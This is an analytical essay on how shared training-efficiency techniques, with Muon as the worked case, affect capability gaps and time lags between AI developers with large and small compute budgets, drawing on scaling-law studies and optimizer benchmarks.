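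For measures without a ceiling, whether the gap closes can depend on whether the ratio of budgets is fixed or growing. When the ratio is fixed and only shared multipliers raise effective compute, the gap vanishes whenever the slope of the measure against log C, the logarithm of compute, fades to zero. When budgets diverge exponentially, Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, assuming it behaves regularly at large budgets. Hardly anything grows that slowly. If the measure were the square root of log C, for example, shared multipliers alone would close the gap, but a richer developer whose budget kept growing faster would pull further and further ahead.

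A widening gap between real developers does not show that shared techniques caused it. Richer developers have also been increasing their budgets faster, which widens gaps on most measures for many years, including some measures on which shared techniques alone would narrow them.

### Which measure suits which question

The right measure depends on what someone wants from the model. Fogelson and colleagues compare a software engineer who has to check a coding agent's work at regular intervals, and wants fewer mistakes between checks, with one who wants to leave the agent alone for as long as possible.

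Whether the gap between the two developers' models narrows or widens depends on how an engineer uses them. METR's data imply that a model can complete tasks five times as long at a 50% success rate as at 80%. Given that relationship and the task lengths in the table, the weaker model's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to about 57%, and the stronger model's rises from 71% to about 76%. For an engineer who checks every hour, the gap narrows from 21 percentage points to just under 20. For one who wants long unattended runs, the gap in task length at a 50% success rate widens from 111 minutes to 152.

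Scientific uses divide in a similar way. A biology group that needs a model to sort microscope images benefits little from further improvement once the model is nearly always right. Loss or error per image is a reasonable measure for this group, and an equal multiplier narrows the gap between the poorer developer's model and the best one on both. Task length is a better measure for a group that wants a model to carry out a research project lasting weeks, and on that measure an equal multiplier widens the richer developer's lead.

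Market share usually depends on which model customers prefer when they can choose either. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to represent such preferences, gives each competitor a strength and sets its chance of winning to its own strength divided by the sum of both. Studies of board-game programs that Fogelson and colleagues review found that strength grows as a power of compute. Multiplying both programs' compute by the same amount therefore raises both strengths by the same factor, and the chance of winning stays the same. Epoch AI reports that people preferred GPT-5 to its smaller relative GPT-5-mini about 56% of the time. If preferences between language models follow the same pattern, a technique that doubled the effective compute of both would leave that figure at 56%.

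The result changes if customers only need a model that is good enough. In chess, a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so extra strength no longer matters to someone who wants to beat people, although it still decides matches between programs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases. In such markets the poorer developer can catch up in everything customers care about. It may still fail to win those customers, because a richer company that was first can build its model into products that people already use and are reluctant to leave. In financial trading or a lawsuit, by contrast, even a very small advantage over the opponent can be worth a lot, so the poorer side may gain little from nearly catching up.

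The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, distinguished contests in which success depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources from those in which it depends on the difference. If effective compute is the resource and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total, the richer developer wins 91% of the time both before and after the doubling. If the chance depends on the difference, the doubling helps the richer side. For example, if a logistic curve gives it a 71% chance when it is 90 units ahead, its chance rises to 86% when it is 180 units ahead. Nobody has established which form better describes a commercial or military contest between AI developers, so a claim that shared techniques preserve the balance in such a contest rests on the untested assumption that success depends on the ratio.

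The capability gap can also be the wrong measure for security. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through making a weapon, the number of developers above that threshold matters more than the distance between them. Suppose the threshold is 15 units of effective compute. The richer developer was already above it, and the doubling lifts the poorer one over it too. If the threshold is 150 units, the doubling lifts only the richer developer over it. A government worried about misuse by small groups should therefore track the absolute level of capability those groups can reach, even if they are falling further behind on some measures.

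Other security questions depend on relative ability. Fogelson and colleagues mention how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast an attack is and how well the attacker can adapt to active defenders. A defender with a better model may be able to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker uses them. But the attacker and defender may need different abilities, so a gap in one ability doesn't show which of them has the advantage.

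### Does the choice of measure settle the answer?

A skeptic could object that this makes the question empty, since people can correctly claim that publication helps poorer developers if they measure loss, or the opposite if they measure task length. Fogelson and colleagues similarly warn that the choice of metric may determine whether capabilities appear to converge or diverge.

Any measure that rises steadily with compute can be rescaled to be convex, concave or straight in log compute without changing how it ranks models. The index from Ho and colleagues is roughly straight in log compute, but its exponential, suitably scaled, is an estimate of task length and is convex. Both rank all models identically, yet an equal multiplier leaves the gap roughly unchanged on the index and widens it on the exponential. Even a complete ranking of models therefore cannot show whether a gap has grown.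 The straightness of the index also depends partly on the S-curve that Ho and colleagues assumed when they built it.

Researchers who study health inequality have the same problem. Suppose a disease kills 20 in every 1,000 poor people and 10 in every 1,000 rich people, and a new treatment lowers these numbers to 12 and 5. The difference falls from 10 to 7, but the ratio rises from 2 to 2.4. *When the technical is also normative* (2022), an assessment of health inequality indices, warns that analysts may present whichever measure best supports their chosen conclusion, and recommends that they state the value judgments behind each measure. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* (2013) notes that reviews of the field typically recommend reporting both differences and ratios, but that many studies still report only ratios.

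Reporting both the relative and absolute gaps is useful because they serve different purposes, and *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* (2013), on the health of mothers and children, argues that the two kinds of measure are complementary for this reason. On the easy test in the table, the poorer developer's model made 2.06 times as many errors as the richer one's before the doubling and 2.09 times as many after it, so it fell slightly further behind in relative terms. But a hospital that pays staff to correct each error cares about the number of extra errors, which fell from 61 to 50 per 1,000 answers. The hospital should choose which figure to use based on its costs, and it can do so before seeing any results.

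The objection therefore applies to scales whose units have no meaning outside the scale, but much less to measures in hours, money, errors or contests won. Someone still has to choose among these measures, but the choice follows from a purpose that others can examine. How each measure changes with compute is a matter of fact. For instance, if Whitfill and colleagues' exponent for task length turned out to fall steeply, the gap in hours would narrow.

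Much of the public disagreement about Chinese and American AI is of this kind. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones on benchmarks while the United States kept a large lead in total compute. He considered the compute lead more important, because a country with more chips can put AI to work more widely. Benchmarks test whether a model can answer a given set of questions, but they don't measure how much work a country's AI can do, which depends on its chips.

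An equal multiplier improves both developers' models and leaves the richer developer ahead on any measure that keeps rising with effective compute. A government contract that goes to the single best model would therefore go to the same developer as before. A multiplier of two also has a limited effect, shrinking the loss gap by 7% and increasing the task-length gap by 37%. By comparison, the richer developer's original tenfold advantage in compute let its model complete tasks 2.8 times as long as the other developer's. But a combined multiplier of ten, about a year of progress at the central guess in Epoch AI's newsletter post, would shrink the loss gap by 21% and make the task-length gap 2.8 times as large.

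## Who reaches a capability first and who gets it later

A capability gap can also be measured in time. The capability lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. Governments preparing for a dangerous capability need to know how long the lag will be, because until followers catch up, only a few companies have the capability and officials know which ones.

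### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of how capabilities spread by adapting one that Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe published in 2020 for savings in training data. They treat an AI system's performance as a function of the money its developer spends on training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. Better chips let a developer buy more operations with the same money, and a technique such as Muon gets more performance from the same operations.

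On a graph of performance against spending, either improvement moves the curve left and up. The leftward move is the access effect, meaning that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The upward move is the performance effect, meaning that any given budget, including the largest, buys a better model. A technique normally has both effects because they come from the same shift of the curve. Where the curve is already flat, there is no performance effect, because moving a flat line to the left doesn't raise it.

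The model has three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as a company that builds AI tools into its products, spend significant sums but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, small collaborations and academic researchers. Suppose a capability requires a level of performance that nobody can reach yet. As efficiency improves, the large investors reach that level first, then the secondary actors, then the compute-limited actors. By then the large investors have moved on to capabilities that the others lack. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

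Developers with less compute may sometimes reach a capability first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. A specialized model that helps someone design a pathogen might need similarly little compute, so a small group could build it first. Developers with more compute may also not notice what their models can do until the public is using them.

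To keep their model simple, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from each improvement, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. In reality, leading companies raise their spending quickly and keep some discoveries secret, which increases their lead. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. But people can also use models they could never have trained, by paying for access, downloading released weights, or stealing a model. They can therefore get a capability much sooner than they could develop it themselves.

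Leaders have less of an advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. The ceiling may exist because users need nothing better or because the training data contain limited information about the task. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more efficient training since then has helped only developers who had not reached that level. Even at a ceiling, a leader with more chips can run more copies of its model, for example to search computer networks for signs of attack.

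Leaders keep more of their advantage in zero-sum competition, where even a small lead is valuable, and in winner-take-all markets, where early profits fund economies of scale. If a technique is published after customers have settled on a supplier, a follower may use it to shorten its capability lag but still not win any business.

### How one shared technique changes the lag

If the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and both amounts grow G-fold a year, the follower lags by log R / log G years. With a ten-fold gap and ten-fold annual growth, the follower reaches each capability 12 months after the leader. Ten-fold growth is close to the historical rate. Fogelson and colleagues use estimates that frontier training compute grew about 4.1-fold a year and that better algorithms and data multiplied its effect by another 2.8 a year, for combined growth of about 11.5-fold.

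Suppose someone publishes a technique with a multiplier of two and both developers adopt it immediately. The leader's effective compute jumps from 100 units to 200 and the follower's from 10 to 20, and both then resume growing tenfold a year.

| Effective compute the capability requires | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 12 months before publication | Just before publication | 12 months |
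| 20 units | 8.4 months before | At publication | 8.4 months |
| 50 units | 3.6 months before | 4.8 months after | 8.4 months |
| 100 units | Just before publication | 8.4 months after | 8.4 months |
| 150 units | At publication | 10.5 months after | 10.5 months |
| 200 units | At publication | 12 months after | 12 months |
| 400 units | 3.6 months after | 15.6 months after | 12 months |

At ten-fold annual growth, a doubling is equivalent to 3.6 months of growth, so the follower reaches every capability 3.6 months earlier. The leader also reaches new capabilities 3.6 months earlier, so the lag shrinks only for capabilities the leader already had at publication. The follower is 8.4 months behind for the first 8.4 months after publication, then falls back to 12 months behind by the end of the year. Real developers release models every few months, so actual lags would fluctuate around these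 values.

A steady stream of published techniques has a more lasting effect because it raises G. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year and algorithms never improved, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by almost 20 months. Shared algorithmic improvements of 2.8-fold a year cut that lag to about 11 months. The follower reaches each capability sooner, but the leader also advances faster, so the ratio of their effective compute stays at ten to one.

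### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens and colleagues measured how much of the progress in language models came from compute and how much from efficiency. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression has this form:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score, adjusted for guessing, and C is its training compute. The period term captures improvements all developers share, the developer term captures what one company consistently does better than others, and the remainder is specific to each model.

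Dividing a term by β converts it into compute on a base-10 log scale. The term for the last period, mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.69 higher than the term for the first, which ended in September 2023. Since β is 0.79, shared progress between those periods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

Growth in compute contributed most to the improvement in the best models. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5 from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of the data, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Growth in compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarize as 80% to 90%. Those shares depend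 on the chosen baselines, because the analysis compares developers with a group of small ones and periods with the first.

Efficiency mattered much more for reaching a fixed, modest score. From the beginning to the end of the data, the compute major developers needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop.

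Both results fit the model of Pilz and colleagues, and both calculations include the same 0.7 points of shared progress. A leading developer adds these points to the gains from its growing budget, which is the performance effect. A developer that only wants to score 15% can instead reach that score with less compute, which is the access effect. Shared progress looks small at the frontier because the compute of the best models in the data grew about 5,000-fold, while shared efficiency grew 7.5-fold.

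The general pattern is more reliable than the exact shares. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure is an outsider's estimate. Even if it is ten times too high, compute still contributes 2.1 of the 2.5 points. Using Llama 2 as the starting point is a bigger problem, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. Pilz and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, at least 12 times Llama 2's, so compute at the frontier grew by at most about 400-fold over the period.

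Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the models whose compute an outsider had estimated. DeepSeek-V3 was the best remaining model, and they still found that compute contributed most. But their figure for V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, is about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. Their figure appears to count all of V3's 671 billion parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion to process each token. With the lower estimate, growth in compute accounts for only about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds between Llama 2 and V3. That would mean DeepSeek came near the frontier mostly through efficiency, while OpenAI got further ahead mostly through scale.

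The 50-fold fall at a fixed score also overstates the drop in the compute needed. Nvidia made the last model in that comparison, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result on 94 billion tokens, and the compute figure covers only that final training. Training the larger model had already taken more compute than training Google's Flan-UL2, the first model in the comparison, so a developer starting from nothing could not have built Minitron for a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's compute.

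The data also exclude reasoning models, which generate long chains of thought before answering, and 770 of the entries are versions of only 211 base models. The 7.5-fold figure is an average. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into a high-compute and a low-compute half, their coefficients imply shared progress of about 51-fold in the high-compute half and 1.7-fold in the low-compute half. Each half has only 61 models and the margins of error are wide, but the difference is a reason to doubt that shared techniques help developers equally regardless of how much compute they use.

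### Do leaders reinvest what they save?

In the lag example, the leader uses the technique to train a better model instead of a cheaper one. If it kept its effective compute on the old path and saved half the money, it would have 100 units of effective compute to the follower's 20, and the lag would fall to 8.4 months and stay there. If the technique instead led it to increase its training budget by half, it would have 300 units to the follower's 20, and the lag would rise to about 14 months.

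Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that leading AI companies reinvest their efficiency gains. He published the essay in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success had led investors to expect lower demand for AI chips. He writes that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, which are efficiency improvements equivalent to having more compute, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. Companies rarely use them to cut costs, he says, because more intelligent models are so valuable: "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models." He adds that companies typically end up spending more than before. He uses this argument in his case for export controls.

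Amodei knows how at least one such company makes decisions, but he also has a commercial interest in the subject. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* reaches a similar conclusion from public data. During the deep learning era, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. According to the essay, DeepSeek's changes to the design of V3 should improve even the largest models, which gives leaders a reason to train bigger ones, whereas distillation mostly helps others reproduce what a stronger model can already do.

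Many people support the same conclusion with the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI considers the analogy weak. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use, though the effect varies across markets. For AI, the outcome depends on how easily businesses can substitute it for other things they pay for, especially labor. If they can do so easily, cheaper AI will take a growing share of spending; otherwise, businesses will keep much of the saving.

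Reinvestment can stop, as it did with computers. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000 as computing became cheaper. The share then fell even though computing kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Something similar could happen to AI if models stopped gaining useful abilities and everyone already had a good chatbot.

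By late 2026 there was no sign that efficiency was reducing spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reported in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. These figures show that efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce spending. They don't prove that efficiency caused the increase, since companies may have spent more because of rising revenue or fear of their rivals, and much of the money pays for serving customers.

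The evidence is stronger for Amodei's narrower claim that leaders turn savings into better models, and the lag example depends only on that claim. A company can reinvest savings this way without buying more chips. But a secondary actor that only wants a model good enough to sort its invoices has little reason to improve it further, and can spend less instead.

### Do small budgets catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns will keep developers with small budgets from falling ever further behind, even if leaders reinvest everything. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the large one's 14-fold.

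The difference between their losses is

ΔL = A[(3.9ᵗC₀)^(−α) − (14ᵗC₀)^(−α)]

where t is the number of years and C₀ the compute that $1,000 buys at the start. Both terms shrink towards zero. The gap is zero at first, grows while the large developer's loss falls faster, and then closes as the large developer runs out of loss to remove. With their main exponent, 0.155, it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to 0.09 by the tenth, when the large developer has over 300,000 times as much effective compute. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the peak comes after about nine years.

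Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large differences in capability a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few companies and trusted organizations can learn to handle powerful models safely. Jayson Lynch, one of the three researchers, told MIT's business school, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

In this model, however, the small developer falls nearly six months further behind the large one every year. Its effective compute after t years equals what the large developer had after 0.52t years, so after ten years it is almost five years behind. The losses converge only because five years of progress eventually make little difference to the loss. The gap can last on measures without a ceiling, as the same researchers accept in their later work with Fogelson.

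How fast the lag grows also depends on how fast shared methods improve, which researchers dispute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, based this estimate on the models that reached each level with the least compute. If a developer with a fixed budget could use all of that progress, its lag would grow by only about three months a year. But a commenter on LessWrong, where the post also appears, considers the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests and because test questions leak into training data.

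The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects Epoch AI's and Amodei's claims of exponential gains in training efficiency. It checks them against nanochat, an open project that matches GPT-2 for 1/600 of the original training cost. The cost fell about 2.5-fold a year over roughly seven years, partly because hardware got cheaper. At that rate, the small developer's lag would grow by about seven months a year.

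Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from actual models is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best MMLU-Pro scores have come close to the best at any price. But large companies also sell cheap models, so this shows that users with small budgets are catching up, not necessarily that developers with small budgets are. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, they found the data inconclusive, though the gap seemed to hold steady or widen.

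They also acknowledge that their argument applies mainly to models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Such a model has a limited amount to learn, and a small developer's model eventually learns most of it. Companies now also train models on data that other models generate, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. A developer with more compute can keep creating harder problems for its models to learn from, so it may not run into the diminishing returns that would let a smaller developer catch up.

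## Whether Muon's saving holds at every scale

The worked examples so far have given rich and poor developers the same multiplier. We can test that assumption with Muon, because several research groups have compared it with AdamW on models of different sizes. Their estimates of Muon's saving range from 1.1-fold to almost two-fold, and the groups disagree about whether the saving shrinks as models grow. If it does, publishing Muon helped small developers more than large ones.

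### Four estimates

Moonshot's estimate is the highest. Liu and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on models with roughly 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's operations to reach the same loss, a multiplier of 1.9 that held steady across these sizes.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) found a smaller saving that shrinks as models grow. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using 20 to 160 tokens of training text per parameter (about 20 is the standard estimate of the best ratio for a fixed amount of compute). For models of up to 520 million parameters, they changed one setting at a time and kept each change that lowered the loss, until no change helped. That search took too much compute for the largest model, so they predicted its best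 settings from those of the smaller models.

Muon's saving over AdamW fell from at most 1.4-fold on the small models to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. The largest models did about equally well on ten common tests, averaging 67.2% with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would end with a slightly higher loss with Muon than with AdamW.

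In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) responded to an earlier version of that work. They trained models of the same widths and depths, but tuned each optimizer thoroughly only on the smallest model and used formulas to adjust the settings for the larger ones. Muon's saving stayed near 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay the same at every size, the saving quickly disappeared.

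The most recent estimate comes from EPFL, a Swiss university. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with 1.2 to 6.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 270 to 810 million. Loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate under both optimizers, and Muon needed 1.55 times less compute to reach the same loss. The confidence interval of 1.49 to 1.63 reflects only the scatter of the runs around the fitted curve. An error in tuning either optimizer could move the estimate outside that range.

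| Study | Parameters | Training text | Tuning | Muon's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 400 million to 1.5 billion | Compute-optimal amount | Muon reused AdamW's settings | 1.9-fold, steady |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 20 to 160 tokens per parameter | Both tuned up to 520 million, then predicted | 1.4-fold, falling to 1.1-fold |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | 20 tokens per parameter | Both tuned at 190 million, then scaled by formula | 1.4-fold, steady |
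| Hägele and colleagues | 270 to 810 million in use per token | 7.5 to 44 billion tokens | Learning rates tuned on the smallest model, then scaled by formula | 1.55-fold, steady |

### Why the estimates disagree

Loss falls so slowly with compute that a tiny difference in loss becomes a large difference in the multiplier. Qiu and colleagues point out that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in the compute required. By the same conversion, the gap between the 1.1-fold and 1.4-fold estimates is about 1.2% of the loss, and a slightly wrong learning rate can easily raise the loss by that much.

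Researchers can make a new optimizer look much faster than AdamW just by tuning AdamW badly. Many papers on new optimizers copied their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a 100-million-parameter model twice as fast. Xin found a similar problem when comparing two versions of Muon, one with constant weight decay and one with scaled decay. Scaled decay appeared to give a 1.52-fold saving when both versions shared the same settings, but most of the difference vanished when Xin tuned each version separately.

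It's less clear that a weak baseline explains Moonshot's result. Liu and colleagues gave Muon the settings they had chosen for AdamW, which should have favored AdamW if they chose them well. Their rule for rescaling Muon's updates also seems to have made Muon perform worse. Hägele and colleagues tried the rule on a 181-million-parameter model and got a noticeably higher loss than with two other rules, and Qiu and colleagues consider it incorrect. Moonshot used larger batches than the other groups, which may partly explain why it reported a larger saving.

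The fall that Wen and colleagues observed probably comes, more specifically, from using the same weight decay setting at every model width. At each training step, weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. AdamW's best learning rate falls as a model's layers get wider, so a constant decay setting shrinks the weights less in wider models. Muon's best learning rate for most matrices barely changes with width, so a constant setting shrinks their weights about as much at any width. Qiu and colleagues found that the shrinkage should fall in inverse proportion to width for both optimizers.

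Wen and colleagues tripled the width of their models, from 512 to 1,536, but the only Muon setting they adjusted as the models grew was the learning rate. They kept weight decay fixed because their searches on models of up to 520 million parameters suggested that one value suited every size. Muon's weight decay may therefore have been up to three times too strong at 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW, a full search at that size confirmed that their predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best, but they reported no such check for Muon.

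One of Qiu and colleagues' tests supports this explanation. When they scaled Muon's learning rate and decay by the rules that work for AdamW, its saving at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1-fold, close to Wen and colleagues' figure for a model of the same shape. When they used their own formulas, neither halving nor doubling the larger models' settings lowered the loss. These results make the steady 1.4-fold saving more credible than the declining one, but settling the question would require rerunning the 1.2-billion-parameter comparison with weaker decay. Qiu and colleagues also warn that their learning-rate formula may need a correction when width varies by more than a factor of ten.

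Muon's saving also depends on the amount of training text. In Wen and colleagues' tests on small models, its saving over AdamW grew with more text, but other optimizers gained more. At 160 tokens per parameter, Muon fell behind Soap and Kron, which also work on whole matrices. At 320, even a modified version of AdamW beat it on the smallest model. Commercial developers often train well past 20 tokens per parameter because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run, so a comparison at 20 is a poor guide to their choice of optimizer.

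Muon also changes how much text a developer should use for a model of a given size. In Qiu and colleagues' setting, the best ratio was 9.6 tokens per parameter for AdamW and 7.4 for Muon. With the same compute, a developer using Muon should therefore train a model about 14% larger on correspondingly less text. Tests that give both optimizers the same ratio may slightly understate Muon's saving.

The prediction that Muon loses at 7 billion parameters extends a fitted curve to a model nearly six times as large as any in the study. If Muon's settings got worse as the models grew, the curve would extrapolate that growing error too. In *AdamW or Muon?*, the blogger lucaslingle ran a more direct test on 4.7-billion-parameter models, with about 22 tokens per parameter for AdamW. Muon was given 14% fewer training steps to offset its slower software, but still reached a slightly lower loss, 2.237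 against AdamW's 2.243.

With an exponent of 0.05, that difference in loss corresponds to about 5% of the compute. Muon's saving was therefore roughly 1.2-fold in arithmetic and 1.05-fold in time. One person ran the experiment, with five learning rates per optimizer, and the 0.006 gap in loss could be partly chance. The result still suggests that Muon keeps some of its advantage close to the size at which the fitted laws predict it would do worse.

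### Saving data, arithmetic and time

A better optimizer can reduce the text a model must process, the number of operations or the time on the chips. For a model of fixed size, the savings in text and operations are almost the same, because every token takes the same number of operations. The estimates in the table cover these savings, but not the optimizer's own operations, which are few in large runs, or any time the chips spend waiting for data.

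The saving in time depends on the software:

time saving = data saving × (Muon's tokens per second ÷ AdamW's tokens per second)

If Muon cuts the data needed by a factor of 1.4 but runs at 95% of AdamW's speed, it cuts training time by a factor of 1.33. If it cuts data by a factor of only 1.1, it must run at 91% of AdamW's speed to match AdamW's training time. Wen and colleagues note that good implementations keep the extra time per step under 10%. By their estimate, a developer training a 1.2-billion-parameter model could therefore lose most of the benefit to slower steps.

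Hägele and colleagues timed Muon and AdamW on conventional models with 181 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia GH200 chips. Muon processed 4.6% to 6.4% fewer tokens per second than AdamW. Doubling the batch size for the largest model cut the slowdown from 4.8% to 2.5%, because the optimizer then ran half as often for the same amount of text. A 5% slowdown would reduce their 1.55-fold saving to about 1.47-fold.

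Muon can run far slower than AdamW on very small models. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared the two optimizers on a single Nvidia A100 chip, using language models with 17.7 million and 33.6 million parameters. They tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimizer in short runs, then trained with each optimizer's best combination from five matched random starts. Given equal data, Muon lowered the final test loss by 4.8% on the smaller model and 7.0% on the larger one, but it ran at 38% and 47% of AdamW's speed. Given equal time, AdamW's average loss over the run was lower by 7.0% on the smaller model and 3.4% on the larger one. The final losses in the equal-time comparison were closer, and on the larger model the difference was within the margin of error.

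Most of this slowdown comes from inefficient use of the chip. Each step processed only 4,096 tokens, so orthogonalization was a large part of the arithmetic. It could have added at most 31% for the smaller model and 47% for the larger one, but the training time per token rose by 165% and 114%. Better software could remove much of the difference. In a single trial, using three Newton-Schulz steps instead of five cut training time by 22% and raised the average loss by only 0.7%. Muon also took less time overall in two tests on small image models, where its software was just as slow but its saving in data was larger.

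Akhtar and colleagues say that their timings don't apply to large models or optimized software. The developer most likely to lose time by switching to Muon is a student with one chip. Zhipu and similar developers have less compute than OpenAI, but they still train on many chips and process far more tokens per step than the student does.

Engineers have been reducing the delays that come with distributed training. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that Nvidia added to its public Megatron software. Each chip handles whole matrices, so it can orthogonalize them without first collecting pieces from other chips. The chips then exchange the updated weights for later layers while they compute the earlier ones, which avoids much of the delay. Akhtar and colleagues cite a variant called MuonBP that raised training speed by a further 8% on an 8-billion-parameter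 model.

Groups that only adapt existing models get little from these improvements. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Muon took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as Adam to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with LoRA, which saves compute by training only small added matrices. In Moonshot's fine-tuning test, Muon produced no gain in quality to offset such a delay.

### Large batches favor large clusters

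A developer can finish a training run sooner by dividing each batch among more chips, but it usually has to make the batch larger to keep the added chips busy. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so at first, doubling the batch halves the number of steps needed to reach the same loss, and the total amount of text stays the same. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, doubling the batch cuts the number of steps by less than half. The run may still finish sooner, but the model has to process more text, so the developer pays for more computation.

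Essential AI (2025), in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, tested how this affects the two optimizers. The San Francisco company calculated the ratio

R(B) = tokens AdamW needs ÷ tokens Muon needs

to reach a given loss with batch size B. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens and Muon 10 billion, R is 1.3. For 1-billion-parameter models, R stayed above one and did not fall as the batch grew. For the easier loss targets, it generally rose. Even if R only stays constant, the number of tokens that Muon saves goes up, because both optimizers need more text at very large batch sizes.

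Essential AI then trained 500-million-parameter models with 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on 8 to 128 chips. Throughout these ranges, a developer using Muon could finish sooner with the same number of chips, or in the same time with fewer.

This benefit favors owners of large clusters. With AdamW, a company with 100,000 chips may reach the critical batch size long before it is using all of them on one model. Muon lets it spread the run over more chips while wasting less text. A developer with 1,000 chips may never need such a large batch, so it gets only Muon's ordinary saving. The richer developer's extra benefit is mostly time. If it finishes a run in two months instead of three, it can release the model a month earlier and lengthen its lead over followers, even if neither developer's effective compute changes.

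Khona and colleagues tested much larger batches. They trained one model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion used per token) on 3 trillion tokens, and another with 72 billion parameters (8 billion used per token) on 1 trillion. Their standard AdamW batch was 25 million tokens. Doubling it made AdamW worse, but Muon kept training well with batches of 50 million and 75 million on the 30-billion-parameter model. In a separate comparison with SOAP, Muon remained stable at about 100 million tokens.

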